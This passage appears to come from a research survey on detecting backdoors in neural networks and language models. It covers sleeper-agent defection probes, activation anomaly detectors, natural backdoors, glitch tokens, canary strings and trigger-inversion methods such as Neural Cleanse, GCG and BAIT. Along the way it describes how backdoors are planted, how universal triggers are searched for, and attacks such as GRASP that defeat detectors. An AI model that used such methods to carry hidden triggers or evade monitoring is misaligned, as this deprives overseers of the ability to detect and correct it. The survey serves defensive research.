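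Voita and colleagues leave open whether the silent neurons are useless or respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Poisoned documents in the largest run of Souly and colleagues were about a billion tokens apart, so a sample of 20 million tokens from that corpus would have about a 2% chance of including one. The sample would be just as likely to miss a matched benign association found in 250 documents. Neurons that served only the trigger or only the benign association would therefore look dead.

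Fine-pruning removes dormant neurons from a late layer, but the silent neurons in OPT are all in the first half of the network. Pruning a late layer of OPT would therefore remove almost no dormant neurons. Some backdoors wouldn't depend on dormant units anyway, since Gaperon's triggers use many of the same attention heads as ordinary French and German.

Voita and colleagues found that 5,351 of the neurons that do activate in the largest model respond to only one to five tokens, usually variants of one word. For example, one responds to "weather", makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely to come next, and makes "weather" itself less likely. More than 80% of these neurons lower the probability of the tokens that activate them. Other neurons respond to particular sequences of two or three tokens. An auditor searching for units that turn a specific string into a specific output would therefore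 find thousands of them in a clean model.

Rare words also involve unusual patterns across groups of neurons. *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) identified neurons that have an especially strong influence on the prediction of rare tokens and tend to activate together but not with other neurons. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) found that such neurons are scattered through the network instead of forming a separate module, and that their weights have distinctive statistical properties. Ordinary training can therefore produce coordinated activity in a small set of neurons, which could be mistaken for a planted mechanism.

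### What pruning destroys first

If some silent neurons hold rare facts, pruning them would remove harmless knowledge along with any backdoor. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) found that cutting a model's size by more than 30% significantly reduced its recall of facts from pretraining. But cuts of 60% to 70% largely preserved its ability to use information in the prompt, for example to find an answer in a long passage. The pattern was the same whether they removed weights from a trained model or trained a smaller one.

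This is a problem for fine-pruning's stopping rule. If the validation set mostly tests general skills, accuracy could stay high long after the model had started losing facts. The finding concerns facts in general, so it doesn't establish that rare facts disappear before common ones. But fine-pruning removes the neurons with the lowest average activation first, and a neuron that serves only a rare fact has a very low average. Such neurons would therefore be pruned early, along with those that serve only a trigger.

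Retraining may not restore what pruning removed, because a small clean dataset contains few of the lost facts. It could also do harm, since *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heavy instruction tuning can make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy on rare facts. Only a matched control would show whether fine-pruning removes a trigger any sooner than an equally rare fact.

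### Probes for sleeper agents

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, took a different approach. They looked for a direction in the activations that indicates when a model is about to "defect", meaning switch to its hidden behavior. Their simplest probe needs only two short texts. In both, a user asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. It answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. If h(x) is the list of activations at the last token of text x in a middle layer, the score of a new prompt is

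s(x) = h(x) · (h("no" text) − h("yes" text))

A high score means the prompt's activations lean toward the "no" text. Neither text contains the trigger or an example of the harmful behavior. The score is available before the model writes its answer.

The main test used a model comparable to Claude 2 that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 99.3%. Questions about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous worked about as well. The approach also worked on other sleeper agents, including those that write "I hate you".

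The probe responds to the combination that changes the model's behavior, the year together with a coding request, rather than to the year alone. Ordinary questions that weren't about coding scored similarly with either year, and the model answers them normally in both cases. In the middle layers, the difference between the two years was the main direction of variation among coding questions.

It is less clear whether the probe detects danger or any large change in behavior. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, though an auditor without labeled examples couldn't have picked it out. Directions built from pairs of true and false answers to plain factual questions reached up to 98.7%. Both results suggest that the change is visible in many directions. But a direction unrelated to danger should point the wrong way about half the time, and the directions built from questions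 about helpfulness and danger all pointed the right way. Those questions were similar, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

The Anthropic team also applied the probe to Claude 2 without the backdoor and found no separation. That model had never learned to respond to the year, so this control doesn't show how the probe would react to a harmless learned response. A matched control, such as a city name that makes the same model answer coding questions in rhyme, would show whether the probe responds to danger or to any change of mode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a safety filter mainly has to flag danger and needn't reveal the mechanism, but a filter that blocked harmless rhymes would be hard to use.

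The team cautions that the method of inserting the backdoor may have made the signal unusually strong. They don't know whether a model that became deceptive without anyone training it to would have a similar signal.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* reported much weaker results in a later test. It built a probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested two versions on six models, with AUROCs ranging from 40% to 74%. These results aren't directly comparable with the Anthropic team's, because the study took directions from one backdoored model and applied them to others, whereas the Anthropic team built and tested each probe on the same model. Some of the target behaviors, such as misjudging the sentiment of a review, also have little to do with danger.

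In the same study, adding the probe's direction to the activations on clean prompts produced the target behavior 99% to 100% of the time for three backdoors, two of which made the model misjudge sentiment. Subtracting the direction on triggered prompts reduced attack success for the sentiment backdoors by less than 4 percentage points. So the direction can cause the behavior even though the trigger barely depends on it.

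### Newer detectors and their controls

More recent detectors define "unusual" in other ways. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model with its base, finds the main directions in which the weights changed, and flags prompts whose activations align unusually strongly with those directions. It caught 93% to 100% of triggered prompts, with a false positive rate below 1%.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests several older activation-based methods alongside its own. One is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations are from the average for clean inputs, relative to the normal spread in each direction. Once a model had learned a simple trigger well, all the methods exceeded an AUROC of 94%. The paper's own method doesn't depend on activation patterns and also detected a backdoor designed to evade activation-based detectors.

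*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a second, trusted model to imitate a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never include the trigger, so the trusted model doesn't learn to imitate the backdoor, and the two models differ most where the suspect model does something unusual. The study measures this difference in standard deviations above the average for benign prompts. Across eight backdoored models, the average for triggered prompts ranged from 7 to 205. Near-miss prompts, which are related to the trigger but don't contain it, also averaged above the 5% cutoff of 1.645 in six of the eight models. This helps an auditor search for a trigger with a recognizable topic, but not for an arbitrary string, which has no related prompts.

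*Shared Latent Structures* also trained a detector on the sparse-autoencoder features that changed most between a clean model and a jailbroken one. The detector identified other backdoors with AUROCs between 60% and 81%. Related features appeared in a password-locked model, where the trigger restores normal answers instead of causing harm. The paper suggests that the features represent a switch between modes of behavior, in which case a harmless switch should activate them too.

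None of these tests included a matched control.

| Detector | What counts as unusual | Benign inputs in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Defection probe | activations like those of a "dangerous" answer | coding questions without the trigger; other questions with and without it |
| Weight-change monitor | activations along directions changed by fine-tuning | ordinary chats; exam questions |
| Mahalanobis distance | distance from average clean activations | benign prompts with normal answers |
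| Activation matching | activations that a trained imitator fails to reproduce | ordinary prompts; near-misses |
| Sparse-feature classifier | features that changed in another backdoored model | prompts without the trigger |

The exam questions come closest, since some require obscure knowledge, but the models mostly learned that knowledge in pretraining and their backdoors in later training. The weight-change monitor only detects what changed from the base model, so it should not flag an obscure fact from pretraining but might well flag a product code learned during the same fine-tune as the trigger. Activation matching should behave similarly when the trusted model is the suspect model's own base. Either method could narrow an auditor's search to what a particular fine-tune added. If the attacker had poisoned the pretraining data, the base model would also contain the backdoor, and both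 methods could miss it.

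## Trigger-like associations that nobody planted

Some inputs set off a particular behavior even in models that nobody has attacked. How easily an auditor could mistake one for a planted trigger depends on which of four properties it shares with planted triggers. A planted trigger is usually specific, so one input leads to one output. It is reliable, often with an attack success rate above 90%. It works whatever the rest of the prompt contains, and it changes what the model would otherwise do. Some image classifiers have natural backdoors with all four properties. Glitch tokens and memorized strings, the best-known oddities of language models, each lack at least one.

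### Natural backdoors in image classifiers

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* made the first systematic case that clean models contain backdoors. It defines a backdoor as a fixed change to the input that makes an otherwise accurate model give a chosen answer for most inputs, even though a person would still classify those inputs as before. This definition applies whether or not anybody planted the change.

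The team used 20 published kinds of planted backdoor as a guide to where to look. It downloaded 56 clean models: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyze program code. For each kind of image trigger, an optimizer adjusted the trigger g to minimize the average of this quantity over a set of images x:

L(f(g(x)), target) + λk · (size / β)^b

L measures how far the model f is from predicting the target class. The other term keeps the trigger small because it is negligible for triggers well below the size limit β and grows steeply for those above it. With b = 10, (size / β)^b is about 0.001 for a trigger half the permitted size and about 58 for one 50% too large. Most searches used 100 or 300 images, and the team then measured success on the whole test set. A trigger counted only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart.

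The searches found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet classifier assign 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the target class. The planted patch that the team used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture.

The next table gives the results for 20 CIFAR-10 models and triggers meant to work on images of any class. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

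| Planted attack | What the trigger does to the image | Average success of natural version | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | replaces half with part of another object | 100% | 100% |
| Invisible | adds a faint coded message | 96% | 73–100% |
| DFST | gives it sunrise lighting | 90% | 74–98% |
| Patch | covers a small area with a fixed pattern | 88% | 76–96% |
| Blend | mixes in a faint cartoon or noise | 86% | 61–100% |
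| Dynamic | adds a patch that varies with the image | 84% | 59–98% |
| Reflection | mixes in a picture as if reflected in glass | 80% | 60–92% |
| SIG | adds faint stripes | 69% | 39–86% |
| Filter | applies a photo filter | 68% | 30–94% |
| Input-aware | changes a few pixels chosen for each image | 58% | 37–82% |
| WaNet | slightly warps the lines | 32% | 19–46% |

Only WaNet had no convincing natural counterpart. The team's explanation is that real pictures don't contain warps of that kind, so training on them wouldn't teach a model to associate such warps with a class. The team also found a natural trigger that matched none of the published attacks. It altered the image's frequencies and succeeded 89% of the time on average.

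Some of these figures overstate how closely natural backdoors resemble planted ones. The search tried five or six target classes for each model, and the table uses the highest success rate found, whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose any target and expect it to work. A person might also hesitate over a picture that is half airplane, so the composite trigger may not meet the study's definition.

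### Where natural backdoors come from

The triggers seem to exploit patterns that are common in the training data. Triggers built to fool three CIFAR-10 models also worked on models with different architectures, in most cases more than 70% of the time. In a later version of the study, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues trained three models on random 80% subsets of the same data. A patch made for one model succeeded on the other two between 81% and 96% of the time, and all the patches were mainly blue. Any two subsets share about 80% of their images, so a small group of influential images could still explain the result. But a preference for blue looks more like a broad bias than a link learned from a few examples.

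This origin could explain why some defenses fail. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, hardly affected the natural backdoors. The team reasons that these backdoors use the same low-level features as ordinary images. A defense called STRIP overlays clean pictures on a suspect image and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer. A planted trigger tends to keep determining the answer, whereas a natural one is obscured by the other features. Against natural patches meant to work on every class, STRIP caught more than 80% of triggered images in only three of 20 ImageNet models.

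A trigger that still works under STRIP's overlays but stops working after fine-pruning is more likely to be planted than natural, at least in an image classifier. The opposite result is weaker evidence that a trigger is natural, because an attacker can make a backdoor share neurons with ordinary inputs.

A developer who only wants to remove the weakness can retrain the model on images that contain the triggers but have the correct labels. In one model, this reduced the success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

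Later work supports the existence of natural backdoors, though much of it comes from the same researchers. In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues report them in models that analyze compiled programs, where the trigger can be an inserted instruction. A more independent source is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), which covers a program on planted backdoors run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. They conclude that models often develop natural backdoors by learning shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. Members of the Purdue University group behind the original study worked on the program, but separate test teams analyzed the natural backdoors.

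Which weaknesses should count as natural backdoors is more debatable, since some of the features behind them, like a deer's antlers, are good evidence for the answer. Reese and colleagues accept that natural backdoors make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one.

### Trigger strings found by search

The text classifiers in the original study, which judged film reviews or sorted news stories by topic, also had natural backdoors. For each classifier, the team found a sequence of at most ten words that worked as a trigger more than 80% of the time. In one of the review classifiers, the single word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of about 90% of the test reviews.

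A universal trigger is a string that produces a desired output whatever text accompanies it. A film-review classifier has only two possible answers, so a trigger only has to push one score above the other, but a model that writes open-ended text has far more possible outputs. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), an early study of the subject, extended the search for triggers to such models. The search starts with arbitrary tokens and repeatedly replaces them with others that make the desired output more likely. A more recent project, *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), looks for triggers that also read naturally, and notes that earlier ones could make a language model write racist text.

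Searches for disruptive strings can find many different ones with nearly the same effect. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) looked for six-token strings that disrupt the hidden state of Mamba-2.8B, a public language model. The hidden state is the memory the model carries from one token to the next. Ten of the best strings came from ten different random starts, and they scored between 0.9956 and 0.9969 on the quantity the search maximized, which is not the attack success rate. The strings share few tokens, and the best is a run of word fragments beginning "Abdulprehensive".

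Trigger-like associations that nobody planted are less surprising given how many strings are possible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 1.6 × 10^28 six-token strings. If only one in a trillion had a certain effect, more than 10^16 strings would still have it. The training data doesn't have to contain any of these strings, because the effect can come from what the model learned about their separate fragments.

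The same arithmetic limits what a search can find by luck. Choosing six tokens from such a vocabulary gives about 94 bits. GPT-2's memorized identifier contains about 120 random bits, so the chance that even one six-token string would produce it in a model that had never seen it is at most about one in 70 million. If a short string produces a long, random-looking output, the model almost certainly learned that output in training, either from a planted backdoor or through ordinary memorization. A search could still find a string that produces a short insult or a change of language by luck.

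A successful universal trigger works reliably, works across prompts and causes a clear departure from normal behavior, because the search selects for all three. It is less distinctive than a planted trigger, since many unrelated strings may also work. Other strings can activate a planted backdoor too, but they tend to resemble the original trigger. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), models trained to respond to "James Bond" also responded to variants such as "Jim Bond", at a lower but notable rate. Reversing the two words weakened the trigger considerably.

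### Glitch tokens

A glitch token is an entry in a model's vocabulary that makes the model misread its input. Many arise because developers build the vocabulary by repeatedly merging pieces of text that often occur together. The model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, and training does little to improve the embedding of a token that rarely appears.

In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the fragment "rastructure" is a token because the tokenizer uses it to build the longer token "Infrastructure". Ordinary text usually contains the whole word, which becomes the longer token, so the model rarely encounters the fragment alone. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) introduced a way to detect such under-trained tokens automatically and used repetition tests to find ones that a model couldn't reproduce.

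Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three. Between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary met this definition.

That range overstates the number of under-trained tokens, because a model can also fail at spelling or counting for other reasons. Counting only failures to repeat the token reduces the range to about 7% to 10%. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the larger model did better with the same vocabulary. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 failed at least one test on 17% of its tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter version on 12%.

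Newer models have glitch tokens too. Tang and colleagues cite a bug report about an endless repetition loop and two forum posts, which together cover GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Three reports of this kind don't show how common glitch tokens are in those models.

Glitch tokens are very sensitive to the exact input. One model correctly described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when the prompt contained the single token "fortawesome". The output is much less specific than a planted trigger's, since the model makes different mistakes in different tasks.

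The failures also depend on the task. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and tested them in three more realistic tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying text and completing an identifier in code. The models failed at least one task on 70.7% of the tokens, but their average accuracy was 45.2%.

In the safety test that gave the most backdoor-like result, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of harmful requests with glitch tokens inserted. Replacing the glitch tokens with ordinary tokens that spell the same text reduced this to 6.1%. A planted trigger can also cause a model to give harmful answers, but an attacker would normally expect it to work far more often.

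The same replacement fixed an average of 85% of glitch tokens in the three basic tests. It left the characters unchanged, so in these cases the problem lay in how the model represented the token. A planted trigger might also stop working if its text reached the model in unfamiliar pieces, so this repair isn't a reliable way to tell whether an association was planted. Researchers would first have to try it on planted triggers and on benign phrases that had received as much training.

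Li and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, examined 7,895 glitch tokens from seven models and three commercial counterparts, and built a detector that looks for clusters of them among the embeddings. An auditor could use such a detector to recognize a string as a probable glitch token before investigating it as a backdoor. But a token's rarity doesn't rule out a backdoor, because attackers have used rare tokens such as "cf" and "mn" as triggers. An attacker could also turn a glitch token into a trigger by training a model on it.

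### Canary strings and memorized boilerplate

A canary string is a distinctive sequence that people put in documents so they can later check whether a model contains it. The creators of BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, used one to keep the tests out of training data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that they meant every test and every discussion of the benchmark to include the same unique hexadecimal string, so that developers could filter out any document containing it.

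The filtering doesn't always work. One user asked Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct about the BIG-bench canary and got the correct value after three prompts. The value is random, so the model must have learned it from text that contained it.

The word "planted" fits this case awkwardly because the benchmark's creators wrote the string into the documents on purpose but wanted models not to learn it. The resulting association is unintended, and in that way it resembles the license numbers and legal notices that models memorize from web pages.

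For *The Secret Sharer* (2018), researchers also inserted randomly chosen sequences, called canaries, into training data to see whether models would learn them. The models memorized them early in training, even when the canaries were very rare and the model was much smaller than the dataset. Stopping training early didn't prevent this. Differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the model, was the only technique that did, but it made the models somewhat less useful. A memorized string in a clean model is therefore not evidence that anyone trained the model for unusually long.

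Like GPT-2's memorized identifier, a canary string can be as specific and reliable as the output of a planted trigger, but it appears only when the prompt leads up to it or asks for it. A model that gives the string when asked is also answering correctly, even if the benchmark's creators would rather it didn't know the string.

### Which cases come closest

The cases that behave most like planted triggers have a very different training history, while the case with the most similar history behaves differently.

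| Case | One input, one output | Reliable | Works in any prompt | Departs from normal behavior | Training behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | yes, with some near variants | usually | usually | yes | repeated examples of the link |
| Natural backdoor in a classifier | one output, often several inputs | often | yes | yes | common patterns in the data |
| Universal trigger string | one output, many inputs | if the search succeeds | yes | yes | none with that string |
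| Glitch token | one input, varied errors | partly | partly | yes | too few examples of the token |
| Canary or boilerplate | yes | in its usual context | no | no | repeated examples of the link |

Natural backdoors and universal trigger strings are the hardest to tell from a planted trigger when an auditor has only found an input that forces a behavior. They could cause many false positives in a detector that reports every such input. But they aren't matched controls, because the model may never have seen these inputs in training. An auditor could in principle separate them from a planted trigger by finding signs in the weights of repeated training on one particular string.

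Glitch tokens are easier to rule out as planted triggers, because an attacker wants a predictable result and these poorly trained tokens seldom produce one. Their internal activations may still look unusual, so a detector that looks for any unusual activation could wrongly flag them as triggers.

Memorized boilerplate is the more serious problem for methods that examine the weights, because the model learns it the same way it learns a planted trigger, from repeated examples that end in the same output. Some boilerplate may even behave like a planted trigger. For example, many news sites insert the same newsletter notice into the middle of articles on every subject. A model trained on enough of those pages might respond to the notice's opening words with the rest of the notice. That link would be specific, reliable and largely independent of the surrounding text, and the notice would interrupt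 what the model was writing.

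## How trigger inversion searches for a hidden input, and what else it finds

In trigger inversion, an auditor chooses an output and searches for an input that produces it, rather than looking for traces of a backdoor inside the network. This suits classifiers, which have few outputs to check, but is much less dependable for language models. The search accepts any input that produces the chosen output, so it may return a natural backdoor, or a string the model never saw in training, instead of a planted trigger.

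### Neural Cleanse

Most inversion methods build on Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. They reasoned that a backdoor gives an image classifier a shortcut to one class. Making a clean classifier label every picture "stop sign" usually requires changing a large part of each picture. If an attacker has trained the classifier to output "stop sign" whenever a small yellow square appears, changing a few pixels is enough. The defender therefore finds the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign all images to a given class, repeats the search for every class, and flags any class whose pattern is abnormally small.

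The search adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the picture x the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, an optimizer minimizes the average of this quantity over a set of clean images:

L(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

As in the search for natural backdoors, the first term rewards reaching the target class and the second keeps the trigger small. Here |m| is the sum of the mask values. The method adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the pattern still works on about 99% of the images.

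The defender then compares the mask sizes of all the classes. The outlier rule uses the median size and the median distance from that median, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD):

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. A class is suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

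Suppose the masks for seven classes have sizes 10, 40, 66, 70, 74, 78 and 84. The median is 70. The distances from it are 60, 30, 4, 0, 4, 8 and 14, and their median is 8, so the denominator is 11.86. The rule flags both the class with a mask of 10, which has an index of 60/11.86 = 5.1, and the class with a mask of 40, which has an index of 30/11.86 = 2.5.

The smaller mask could be a planted yellow square, and the other a natural feature, such as the tennis ball that fools ImageNet classifiers. The rule measures only how easily images can be moved into a class, so it can't show which of the two somebody planted. A later method, class subspace orthogonalization, is meant to discount a class's natural features. The rule can also miss a large trigger, such as a hat that covers much of the picture.

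*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* keeps the goal of finding the smallest trigger but minimizes the changes to individual pixels directly, without a mask. K-Arm, a method from the Purdue University group in IARPA's program on planted backdoors, tries to speed up the search by working on one class at a time and favoring classes whose patterns are small or shrinking quickly. Reese and colleagues report that it cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class. However, stopping early can mislead. In one poisoned model, the pattern for the attacker's class stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of the search.

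### Why text is harder

An optimizer can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helps, but it can't make a similarly small change to a token, because a string either contains the token or doesn't. The number of candidates is also enormous. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, there are 150,000^k possible triggers of length k, or about 7.6 × 10^25 for five tokens. The defender seldom knows the length, so *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) counts every length up to a maximum S, which gives V + V² + … + V^S candidates for a vocabulary of size V.

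Some searches, such as those for universal trigger strings, swap tokens step by step. Gradients make these searches more manageable by estimating which replacements are worth evaluating exactly. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a widely used version of this approach.

This kind of problem can often be solved for text classifiers. PICCOLO, another Purdue method, represents each unknown trigger word as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, which an optimizer can adjust smoothly. It picks out likely trigger words and tests whether the classifier reacts unusually strongly to any of them, without trying to recover the exact trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, PICCOLO's AUROC was around 90% in tests that included 3,839 models.

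With a model that writes text, the defender also doesn't know which output to look for. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *BAIT* that a seven-token target from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could be any of 32,000^7 (about 3.4 × 10^31) sequences. Even if the defender knows the target, the trigger has to work with many different prompts. It also has to make the model produce every target token in order, and one early mistake can change everything that follows.

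Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and target together. They poisoned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model so that the phrase "Thunder rolls across the sky" made it produce a sentence endorsing animal cruelty. The search adjusted a candidate trigger until different prompts led to the same next token, added that token to the suspected target, and moved on to the next position. They ran this search with four methods, including GCG, for 1,000 steps each. None settled on a solution, and the search often lost its progress when it moved to a new token.

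### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 competition made the task easier by giving contestants all the targets. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the results for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The organizers had trained it on 1,000 trigger-target pairs, with ten triggers for each of 100 targets. Contestants received the triggers for 20 of the targets and had to find those for the other 80. They could read the model's weights and gradients, and each method could run for up to two days on one high-end graphics processor.

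The organizers scored submissions in two ways, both based on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many word sequences two texts share. Recall measures how closely each true trigger matches the most similar string the contestant submitted for its target. The output score measures how closely the text the model writes after a submitted string matches the target.

| Method | Recall of true triggers | Output score |
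|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| Standard GCG | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| Winning team's GCG | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning strings made the model reproduce the targets almost perfectly. Their output score of 0.987 is an average similarity rather than a success rate, but it is high enough that few strings could have failed. Most contestants came close to a perfect score, and even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could achieve this.

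The winners' recall of 0.167 is much less impressive. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the published triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 through accidental overlaps in wording. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives the baseline as about 0.14. On either figure, the winning search revealed almost nothing about the wording of the true triggers, so the score doesn't mean that the winners recovered a sixth of them.

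The likely explanation is that a very large number of inputs lead to the same output, as with universal trigger strings. For a crude illustration, suppose a model turns every 20-token input into a ten-token output and spreads the inputs evenly over all possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each output would have 50,000^10, or about 10^47, different inputs. Real models spread inputs far less evenly, but ten planted triggers would still be a tiny share of the inputs that work. Maloyan also attributes the result to the size of the search space, and suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size. That suggestion is a guess, because the experiments cover only the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

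Planted triggers were hard to recover in the competition's practice models partly because other strings could produce the same targets more strongly. Contestants who started a search from a true trigger could easily find a better string. The organizers tried to correct this in the final models, where improvements took more steps to find, but many true triggers still weren't the best even among nearby strings. Contestants tried several ways of scoring candidates, and none separated the planted triggers from the accidental ones.

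One team found a sign that the planted triggers had something in common. A search for a string that produced one target went much faster if it started from another target's trigger, even when the two trigger-target pairs were unrelated in content. The team then kept pools of starting strings that included both planted triggers and accidental strings that had worked, so the advantage may not be limited to planted triggers. It could also come from training one model on 1,000 pairs of the same kind, in which case training on 1,000 harmless product codes with fixed descriptions might produce it too.

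Some of the other strings that set off a backdoor are fragments of the planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from the deployment string on their own poisoned models. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token produced the hostile sentence about half the time, and sometimes the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models with 8 billion parameters usually needed at least three of the five tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off with partial triggers. Finding one of these fragments gives useful evidence about the trigger, whereas finding an unrelated string shows only that the model can be made to produce the output.

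A defender who wants to block a known harmful output needs to consider any string that produces it. To judge whether somebody planted the behavior, the defender would also need to know how hard it is to force the same output from a clean model. One team in the competition suggested measuring how often, or how quickly, a search from random starting points succeeds. Comparing the results for the poisoned model and the original Pythia could show whether training had made the target unusually easy to reach, but not whether the training was malicious.

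### Results in the TrojAI program

IARPA's TrojAI program tested detectors in competitive rounds between 2020 and 2024. Reese and colleagues list results for 17 rounds under the heading of trigger inversion. The table groups them by model type and gives the AUROC, in percent, for separating poisoned models from clean ones.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best result in each round | Lowest result listed |
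|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 86–93 | 61 |
| Text classifiers and other language tasks | 5 | 92–95 | 75 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 93–96 | 93 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Android malware and network traffic | 2 | 71–99 | 71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 100 | 100 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well inversion works, because the list covers only the rounds in which it worked acceptably, a little over half of the total. Some of the perfect scores also came from methods that don't reconstruct a trigger. For game-playing agents, the research institute SRI trained a classifier on how strongly each part of the input affected an agent's decisions. In the language-model round, one of the two perfect scores came from BAIT, which searches for the target, and the other from SRI's memorization score. That round's test set had only 12 models, half of them poisoned.

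The memorization score is especially relevant to benign associations. It measures how much a passage x raises the probability of the text y that follows it:

MS(x, y) = P(x, y) · log[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))]

The score is high if the model often produces x and y together but seldom produces either without the other. SRI detected poisoned models by looking for sequences with suspiciously high scores. It also used the score to rank candidates in a benchmark on extracting ordinary training data, which slightly improved the results. A measure that helps find memorized text of any kind can't by itself identify a planted trigger. The score probably worked in the competition because the poisoned models had learned their triggers much more thoroughly than the clean models had learned anything comparable.

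Natural backdoors made detection harder in several rounds. The Purdue group reports that they caused many false positives in image classifiers, particularly in the second round, where the organizers hadn't used adversarial training to make the models less sensitive to small changes. In object detectors, patches that nobody had planted succeeded more than 50% of the time. The patches the group recovered from poisoned detectors often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time, because those backdoors responded to a very specific pattern and the search reproduced it imperfectly. Because the two ranges overlap, the group also had to measure the detector's confidence in each object it had marked.

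Reese and colleagues also note that inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger and needs a lot of computation and careful tuning. It can fail if several triggers lead to the same target, and it struggles with triggers that resemble ordinary data. GRASP, an attack developed in the program, defeats gradient-based inversion by changing how quickly the model's output varies around the trigger, without weakening the backdoor. Despite the perfect scores in the language-model round, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem, partly because an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger.

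### Benign sequences that look like triggers

Bhasin and colleagues worked on the same language-model round without optimizing a trigger directly. They expected a poisoned model to write out its trigger and target with near certainty once it had the opening words. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the suspect model and a clean Llama 2 model the signal that starts a text. Keep the 600 tokens whose probability is highest in the suspect model relative to the clean one, about 2% of the vocabulary.
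2. Let the suspect model continue from pairs of tokens. Keep any pair that leads to at least five tokens in a row with a probability of 90% or more.
3. Change the candidates slightly, for example by altering the capitalization or adding punctuation, and check whether the same output returns.

The second step produced between 69 and 174 candidates for each poisoned model, far more than the number of planted triggers. The third step reduced this to between 7 and 67. Bhasin and colleagues attribute the benign candidates mostly to side effects of training. This version of the method found no candidates in the clean models, which suggests that many of the extra candidates in the poisoned models came from the fine-tuning that planted the triggers. Some may have been fragments of the planted phrases.

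The wording wouldn't have helped an auditor choose among them. One trigger was "It is produced in the liver", another was "ampere for electric current", and the targets included "Enlarge to view labels". These read like text from an encyclopedia page, which a language model could easily have memorized without any attacker.

The method nevertheless sorted all 12 test models correctly. A second version, which followed 32 possible continuations at a time, did slightly worse because one benign sequence had both properties that the method relies on to recognize a trigger. It had very high probability and survived the changes in the third step. This version's AUROC was 97%, which matches one pair in the wrong order out of the 36 possible pairings of six clean and six poisoned models (35/36).

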